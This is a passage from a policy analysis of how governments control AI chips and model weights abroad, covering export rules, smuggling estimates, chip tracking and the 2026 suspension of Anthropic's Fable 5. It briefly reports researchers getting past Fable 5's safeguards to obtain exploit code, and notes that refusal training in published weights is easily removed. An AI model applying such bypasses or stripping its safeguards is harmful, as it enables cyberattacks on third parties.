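Until recently, this basis for authority also had a large gap. In October 2023, BIS required a license to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, but the rule did not expressly cover renting (National Law Review, 2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently still rent them from a data center in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

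Earlier BIS guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), supported this reading. Under that guidance, computing services were outside the export rules because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS has also loosened its limits on buying chips. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has reviewed applications to export certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

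In January 2025, the Biden administration responded to the spread of chips with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers, required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, controlled the export of some models' weights. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, which took another year and a half, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

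### The remote access rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public can still comment. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers and the control on weights.

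Its main provision requires exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if they know that it gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

American export law measures chip speed by total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, doubled because each step is two operations, then multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. A TPP of 4,800 is enough to bring a chip under export controls, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2025). Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group.

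Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which would fill fewer than five racks. The Stargate site in Abilene has at least 300 times that amount.

To estimate how many operations this capacity could perform in a year, we first divide 12 million by 16 bits, which gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chips could perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If a training run achieves 40% of the theoretical peak, which is reasonable for a well-managed run, the total is about 9.5 × 10²⁴. This is just under the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The threshold is low by the standards of leading developers, but a company that stayed just below it could still train a substantial model every year.

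BIS anticipated that operators might divide their capacity to stay under the limit, so the 12 million TPP limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as a single whole, even if the links are purely digital. But a customer could apparently rent smaller amounts from several unrelated companies and train one model on all of them at once. Each company would see only its own part and would not know about the others.

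The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts giving Chinese companies access above the threshold, that change of use counts as a transfer that needs a license. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, including American operators and operators that had no part in importing them. Data centers that were already selling significant capacity to such companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise, they may "face future export restrictions". Computing used only to recommend products or content to users is exempt if the exporter reports it.

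Exporters are supposed to find out who the data center's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data center will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes the exporter knew about the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the inquiry can extend to customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company. Chip sellers are thus expected to vet foreign data centers, although their only real sanction is to refuse a sale.

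A separate provision requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This makes it easier for American companies than for local ones to equip data centers in those countries, which should also strengthen US authority over data centers through their operators.

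The rule has two weaknesses, one in its legal basis and one in its reach. First, Congress may not have given BIS the power to regulate computing services. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by November 22, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Second, chips in American data centers have not been exported. The National Law Review points out that the rule's text does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing services in Virginia that it now needs a license to rent in Malaysia. The US government would, however, have territorial authority over the Virginia site.

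BIS has also reinterpreted the 2023 rule. It now maintains that chips were always "for" a Chinese company if that company had remote use of more than half of a data center's computing power, and it has told violators to report themselves. This reading may close part of the gap below 12 million TPP, because a small data center that serves mostly Chinese customers could need a license under the older rule. It also exposes companies to penalties for arrangements they had reason to think were lawful, which may make foreign operators more reluctant to rely on American chips.

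### The threat to tax American builders

On November 20, the day after the rule took effect, President Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he gave no rate or date and acknowledged that he had not yet told his officials about the tax. He also said he would not allow a proposed data center in Finland.

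Trump named no law that would authorize the tax. Congress has the power to tax, and a president can impose a tax only if Congress has delegated that authority, as IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) explains. TechRadar's later article *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* still described the tax as a threat, with no policy in force.

Such a tax would use the owner's nationality to increase the share of compute on American territory. Trump argued that China would otherwise take the data centers. But the tax would not reduce foreign demand for computing, and if American companies stopped building abroad, companies from other countries would probably meet some of that demand. The United States would then lose its claim over the operators of those sites and have to rely more on export law. The tax also conflicts with the previous day's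 rule, which makes it easier for American companies to equip data centers in five foreign countries.

### Physical possession

The host state can send police or soldiers into a data center on its territory, regardless of any contract. An American company may own every chip inside and have a contractual right of access, but only the host's courts can order the local police to honor that right. The company's home government can impose sanctions or cut off the supply of new chips, but neither measure gets the machines back.

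A host government that seizes a data center gains custody of the chips, but it may take longer to gain control over how they are used. The operator could lock accounts and delete encryption keys from abroad if it had enough warning. A government with capable engineers could probably install new software on the chips and run its own models for as long as it could find spare parts.

The host might be able to obtain model weights without seizing anything. An operator can encrypt the weights in storage, but the chips have to use the decrypted numbers when the model runs. Someone with prolonged physical access to working machines therefore has a chance of extracting them, though newer chips that encrypt their own memory make this much harder. If a technician or intelligence officer secretly copied the weights, the data center would keep running as usual and the owner might never find out.

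These risks are central to the dispute over large AI data centers in the Gulf. The planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi would hold about half a million chips if it used as much power per chip as Abilene. Supporters of such projects argue that American operators would control the machines, and that blocking the projects might lead Gulf states to buy from China. Opponents answer that American control would last only as long as the host government permitted it. Both sides can be right, because American operators could control the machines in ordinary years and still lose that control in a crisis.

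The November rule addresses this partly through preapproval of companies. Holland & Knight reports that the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, except in transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale list only the five new countries, perhaps because they count the Emirates among the countries for which the rule restores an older requirement. Preapproval can screen out buyers who would resell chips or rent them to the wrong customers. It does much less to prevent seizure, because the government, not the approved company, would make that decision.

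Neither side's argument covers an attack by a third country. On March 1, 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, even though Iran had no legal authority over them.

Reports differ on what the drones hit. AFP's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) relays Amazon's account that drones directly struck two sites in the Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026) counts three damaged sites in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, but later mentions only two direct hits in the Emirates. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) describes the Bahraini target as a separate commercial facility. Amazon's count of three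 is the most credible, since the company knew which buildings were its own and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahraini site because AWS hosted American military work there, and AWS declined to comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. If the claim is true, the operator's nationality, which gives the US government some authority over a data center abroad, also gave Iran a reason to attack it.

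AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", which are separate data centers with their own power and cooling, so that the region keeps running if one fails. The March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. News outlets reported further strikes on Bahrain in the following weeks. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of one at the start of April, but w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* found no new event on Amazon's public status page. By September, several Bahraini zones were damaged and the region was effectively offline, which suggests at least one of the later reports was correct.

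*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months after the first attack, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers, however, had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A bank with copies in several countries could recover the same way. Such copies would equally help a developer whose dangerous model a government was trying to shut down, since the developer could lose an entire data center and restart the model in another country.

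## Chips that reach buyers the licensing states meant to exclude

A government can use its authority over a data center only if it knows which chips are inside. It can lose track of chips when they are diverted, meaning that they reach a user or are put to a use that their export license excluded. Every border between the factory and the final user makes diversion harder to detect and punish.

### Where the records end

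Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which add other companies' components and sell the finished machines to data centers or cloud providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He admitted that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips and blamed "our customers' customers' customer", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports.

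Each company in such a chain usually knows only its own customer. If each of four sales has a 90% chance of leaving an honest record that an investigator can obtain, the chance that all four do is 66%. If one sale takes place in a country that shares little with foreign investigators, and its chance is only 50%, the chance of obtaining all four records falls to 36%. The least cooperative country on the route therefore hinders an investigation most, and the people diverting the chips can choose a route that includes such a country.

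Countries also forbid different things. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese police have no reason to look for the sellers.

Mismatched customs records sometimes indicate where chips were diverted. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it isn't proof, because two customs services may classify the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment started.

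The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, shows how slowly a cross-border inquiry can move. According to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, the US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department was still investigating in December 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. American investigators can demand records from Nvidia, but they need Singapore's help to get Megaspeed's records and Malaysia's help to search its data centers.

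### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute. The estimate covers only chips physically inside China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, first from chips leaving the lawful supply chain and then from chips reaching Chinese buyers. The first, or "diversion", estimate starts with allegations from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting machines equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The other involves Megaspeed,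 which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro machines were diverted, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. In a rough calculation, the midpoints of these ranges plus 30,000 for the smaller cases come to 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces this to 153,000. Dividing that figure by the share of smuggling that comes to light gives the total.

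| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 56% |
| 25% | 612,000 | 34% |
| 60% | 255,000 | 18% |
| 80% | 191,000 | 14% |

The last column assumes that China has another 1.2 million H100-equivalents that it bought legally or made, a figure that follows from Epoch AI's comparison of the alleged total with China's other compute. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection accounts for nearly all of the range.

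Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI chose a central value of 25% partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%. Using 60% instead of 80% would raise only the low end of the smuggling estimate, by about a third.

The "resale" estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

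Epoch AI averages the two estimates, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the range, because an error in one estimate may offset an error in the other. But both depend heavily on what journalists have found. If reporters have missed a large smuggling channel, both estimates will be too low, and the published interval is probably too narrow.

Two earlier estimates are similar, but they provide little independent support. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data patchy and likely unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS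 estimate to 2025 and reached a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's resale model also borrows from the CNAS model, including its range for sales per seller, so a mistake there would affect all three estimates.

Official statements are mostly about particular cases. In the indictment over the Supermicro servers, the Justice Department alleges that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). At the same price for a given level of performance, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate, and the full median would cost almost $12 billion. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with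 deals above $100 million each. This evidence is consistent with almost any figure in Epoch AI's range. Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't show how much.

The outcome of the Megaspeed investigation would narrow the estimate. With a detection rate of 25%, the rough calculation gives a total of 435,000 if none of the missing chips reached China and 790,000 if all of them did. A random audit would help even more, because it would not depend on guessing how much smuggling escapes notice. If inspectors looked for 1,000 randomly chosen chips exported to a region and could not account for 50, the estimated missing share would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. They would still have to find out how many of the missing chips had gone to China.

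### The Cold War precedent

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members were most NATO countries and Japan. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen.

Officials from CoCom's member states met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could request an exception by showing that the item had lost its military significance or was unlikely to have a military use. CoCom never became a treaty, and Lind and Mastanduno describe it in *Hard Then, Harder Now* as an informal "gentlemen's agreement".

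CoCom tried to make independent holders act like joint holders. Its members were supposed to decide together what the Soviet Union could buy, but any country whose companies made a machine could supply it on its own, so the Soviet Union needed only one willing seller.

In 1987, American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track. An investigation found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines in violation of CoCom's rules. The machines went to the Leningrad shipyard that made the propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but reconsidered when it learned that French companies were selling similar equipment. The French government defended those sales partly by saying that CoCom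 "did not work very well".

Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls also tend to expand, which makes such defections more likely. American officials came to see manufacturing know-how, much of which also had civilian uses, as more important than finished products. Presidents used controls to punish the Soviet Union for its conduct, and members of Congress criticized officials who seemed lenient. Exceptions grew into the thousands per year during the détente of the 1970s, but in the 1980s the US Defense Department still wanted to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to companies in allied countries, and European governments told their firms to ignore them.

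Some evidence suggests that CoCom worked. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet acquisition of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

Critics of CoCom argue that the Soviets obtained much of what they wanted anyway, and fell behind because they could not use it well. Using documents supplied by a Soviet defector, the Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Mountain's figure, though the two may cover different technologies. Soviet factory managers risked missing their production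 quotas if they adopted a new process. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, the West was using newer technology.

These explanations are compatible. An economy that is slow to copy technology suffers more from a delay in getting it, so Soviet inefficiency may have made a leaky embargo more effective. Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to work less well against China, whose companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet ones were. China is also the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whereas the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade.

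Their example of the Chinese company DeepSeek is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek released a highly capable model in January 2025 after reportedly training it on fewer and less advanced chips than its American rivals used. But a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If so, its success is partly evidence of poor enforcement, as well as of what Chinese engineers can do without the best chips. China is also far from replacing the chips it cannot import, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

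The Soviets could turn to a rival maker for milling machines, but a Chinese buyer cannot easily do the same for leading AI chips, because TSMC makes almost all of them. The suppliers who might break the export controls are the many companies that handle the chips after the first sale. A chip is also ready to use when it arrives. The buyer needs software and engineers to run it but does not have to learn how to make it, so a buyer's weak manufacturing would protect the West much less than it did in the Cold War.

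### Checking where a chip is

One way to track chips after the first sale is to make them report their location. Nvidia's software for this, Fleet Intelligence, runs on the customer's servers and sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia developed a way to estimate where chips are from network delays.

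The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a message from a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It therefore cannot be on Hainan, an island in the far south of China almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away.

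A slow answer proves much less, since the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. The test can confirm that a chip is near a particular server, but it can't locate a chip that is farther away. It also depends on where the servers are. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so showing that a chip there is outside China would require a nearby server and an answer within about a thousandth of a second.

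A location check also has to confirm which chip is responding, because a correct location might otherwise belong to a different machine. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence can use cryptography to confirm a chip's identity on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

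A chip whose identity and location have been verified may still be used by a prohibited customer. A processor in a Malaysian data center would pass both checks whether its user was a local hospital or a Chinese company renting it over the internet. Distinguishing the two requires examining the data center's customer records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that enforcing existing policies requires "Know Your Customer" rules, which would make cloud companies identify whoever rents their chips.

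The software also cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged an early version unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. But in November 2026, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian companies that wanted official partner status to install it, and at the end of that month it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", or specialist AI cloud companies, outside the United States.

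The software now covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if these were all B200s, 100,000 would be just over 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. While participation is voluntary, inspectors can't infer anything about a chip's location from a missing report. If every exported chip had to report, inspectors could list the chips that had stopped reporting and visit their last known locations. Some would be broken or in storage, but inspectors would have far fewer chips to check when looking for diverted ones.

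In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. Its own rollout suggests that tracking is feasible when customers cooperate, but doesn't show how well it would work against an owner determined to defeat it.

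### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defense bill. Negotiators had not released the final text at the time. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

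The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or later move abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose periodic inspections as the mechanism instead of a device inside the chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, and that an operator with advance notice could remove evidence before the inspectors arrived. The department could presumably fix this in its regulations.

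The defense bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. This could make smuggling more profitable. The Financial Times found that after the United States restricted an older Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China by July.

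A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, could raise the detection rate by rewarding whistleblowers. It would pay them 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A reward of that size might persuade an employee to report a diversion that customs officers would miss. The bill had passed the Senate but still needed a House vote when that report appeared.

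Under the March version of the Chip Security Act, a chip already installed abroad would need a security mechanism only if someone moved it. The year allowed for writing the rules could matter even more, because if the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the compute that exists at the end of that year will have been sold after the Act became law.

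## Copies of model weights in many countries

When someone copies a model's weights, the data center still has the originals and the model runs as before, so an auditor can't detect the copying by taking inventory, as they could if smugglers took a chip. The only trace may be a line in a network log, and someone who copies the file to a portable drive inside the building may not leave even that.

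Copying a model's weights takes very little time. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in four bits (half a byte) each, so the whole model takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An ordinary data center connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer that in about 21 minutes.

Once a copy of a model's weights gets out, nobody can reliably ensure that every copy is deleted. A government searching for a stolen chip is looking for a single object. With stolen weights, it can demand that the thief delete the file and even send an inspector to watch, but the thief may already have made another copy. Control over weights therefore depends mostly on measures taken before the first copy gets out.

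### Where the weights sit

A developer can keep its model weights in its home country and let foreign customers send queries over the network. It can also put copies in its own data centers abroad, install a copy on a customer's machines, or publish the weights. The developer and its government keep very different powers depending on the option.

| Location of the weights | Knowing who has them | Preventing dangerous use | Stopping a use under way | Recovering or destroying copies |
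|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, reached over the network | Yes, barring theft | Yes, by screening customers and queries | Yes, by closing accounts | Not needed, since customers have no copy |
| Developer's data centers abroad | Mostly, but the host might copy them secretly | Yes, while the developer keeps use control | Yes, from headquarters or by order of the host | The developer can delete its own copies but not a secret one |
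| Customer's machines | Only the first recipient | Only by contract and law | Only through the customer or its government | Only on the customer's word |
| Published | No | No | One user at a time, if police find the machines | No |

Developers lose the most control when the weights reach machines they do not run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers can monitor use, filter queries and ban users only if they control access to the model. They can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can often undo it easily. Once one person has published the altered weights, others can use them without knowing how to remove the training.

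The developer of a published model does not even learn who is using it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to Z.ai, so the company could not see what CAISI asked.

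NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, raises the same problem about military research by hostile states. OpenAI told the agency that it had disrupted several state-linked groups that were using its models for cyber operations, and could not have done so if the groups had been running the models on their own hardware. But the agency observes that the groups chose a closed model, so keeping weights at home does not by itself keep dangerous users away, though it gives the developer a chance to catch them.

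Publishing model weights in one country also weakens the laws of others. NTIA points out that if one country bans open-weight models and another allows them, the first has to block foreign websites to enforce its ban. The most permissive country with a capable developer then decides for everyone whether the weights are available, as in the unilateralist's curse.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two events in the summer of 2026 showed how much the location of weights matters. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending software against attack.

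At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the order arrived.

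The Commerce Department sent the order in an unpublished letter, according to the National Law Review. Tech Policy Press writes that export law developed around transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. Fable 5's customers received only the model's answers to their queries, not the model itself. The order is also hard to reconcile with earlier BIS guidance that treated computing services as outside the export rules.

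The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using their method, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same code, including its own older models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order cut off one source of an ability that people could still get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company.

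In a June 26 letter described by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was at first restored only to approved American organizations. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

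Central custody of the weights made it possible to repair the model as well as to cut off access to it. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, and every user of Fable 5 got the filter when the model returned. The cutoff was crude, since an order meant for foreigners also cut off Americans.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. Between those dates, the British and American institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it completed in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not mean that K3 could break into a well-protected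 company.

K3 was still well behind the best American models. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable of them. In a separate test with 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 vulnerabilities.

The two institutes published these results four days before the weights came out. Neither institute's government had authority over Moonshot AI, so only the company or the Chinese government could have prevented the release. After July 27, even they could not withdraw the model. If researchers found a flaw in K3's safeguards, Moonshot AI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

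*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) lists responses that Washington has reportedly considered: trade restrictions on Moonshot AI, sanctions, and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. These measures could keep K3 out of American cloud services, but they would not remove copies already downloaded. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. K3's license also offers limited control. It requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, which might restrain a cloud company but not a criminal group.

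American law has never controlled model weights once they are published. The Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce and BIS has now rescinded, controlled only the weights of closed models, though it was otherwise very broad. According to the National Law Review, it required licenses worldwide and covered models trained in any country at facilities built around American chips. China is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models, but those too could affect only unpublished models.

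### The cost of having a switch

Supporters of central custody can point to June as proof that a government can stop the use of a dangerous model within hours. Many foreign governments saw that speed as a threat. According to the National Law Review, President Macron of France objected at a G7 summit that month that Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. He argued that this power would harm both the countries that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it.

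The argument that the June order could drive customers away is stronger than the evidence that it did. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many models. But Chinese open-weight models had been gaining ground for a year and a half, so the order can't explain most of that share. Price explains some of it. AISI estimates that one long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

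A country that wants a model nobody else can switch off would struggle to build one from scratch, because American and Chinese organizations control most of the computing power for developing leading models. Many "sovereign" models therefore start from weights that someone else has published. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION both build on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each country then has a copy that it can run without anyone's permission.

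Each suspension could therefore reduce the number of people the next one affects. If, for illustration, each suspension led 10% of the remaining foreign users to move to weights of their own, a sixth suspension would affect only 59% of the original number. The true percentage probably depends on whether customers think the government had good reason to act, which they could not easily judge because Commerce did not publish its letter.

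Kahn quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who compares the order to American limits on exporting encryption software in the 1990s, which generally failed. The comparison fits Kimi K3 better than Fable 5. People ran encryption programs on their own computers, where no government could switch them off, whereas Fable 5 ran only on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled.

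### How far behind the open-weight models are

The value of keeping a model closed depends on how soon an equally capable one can be downloaded. Researchers measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's test score, then counting the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October. CAISI's and AISI's figures also vary with the model and the kind of test.

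| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average of the leading models | General | 4 months |
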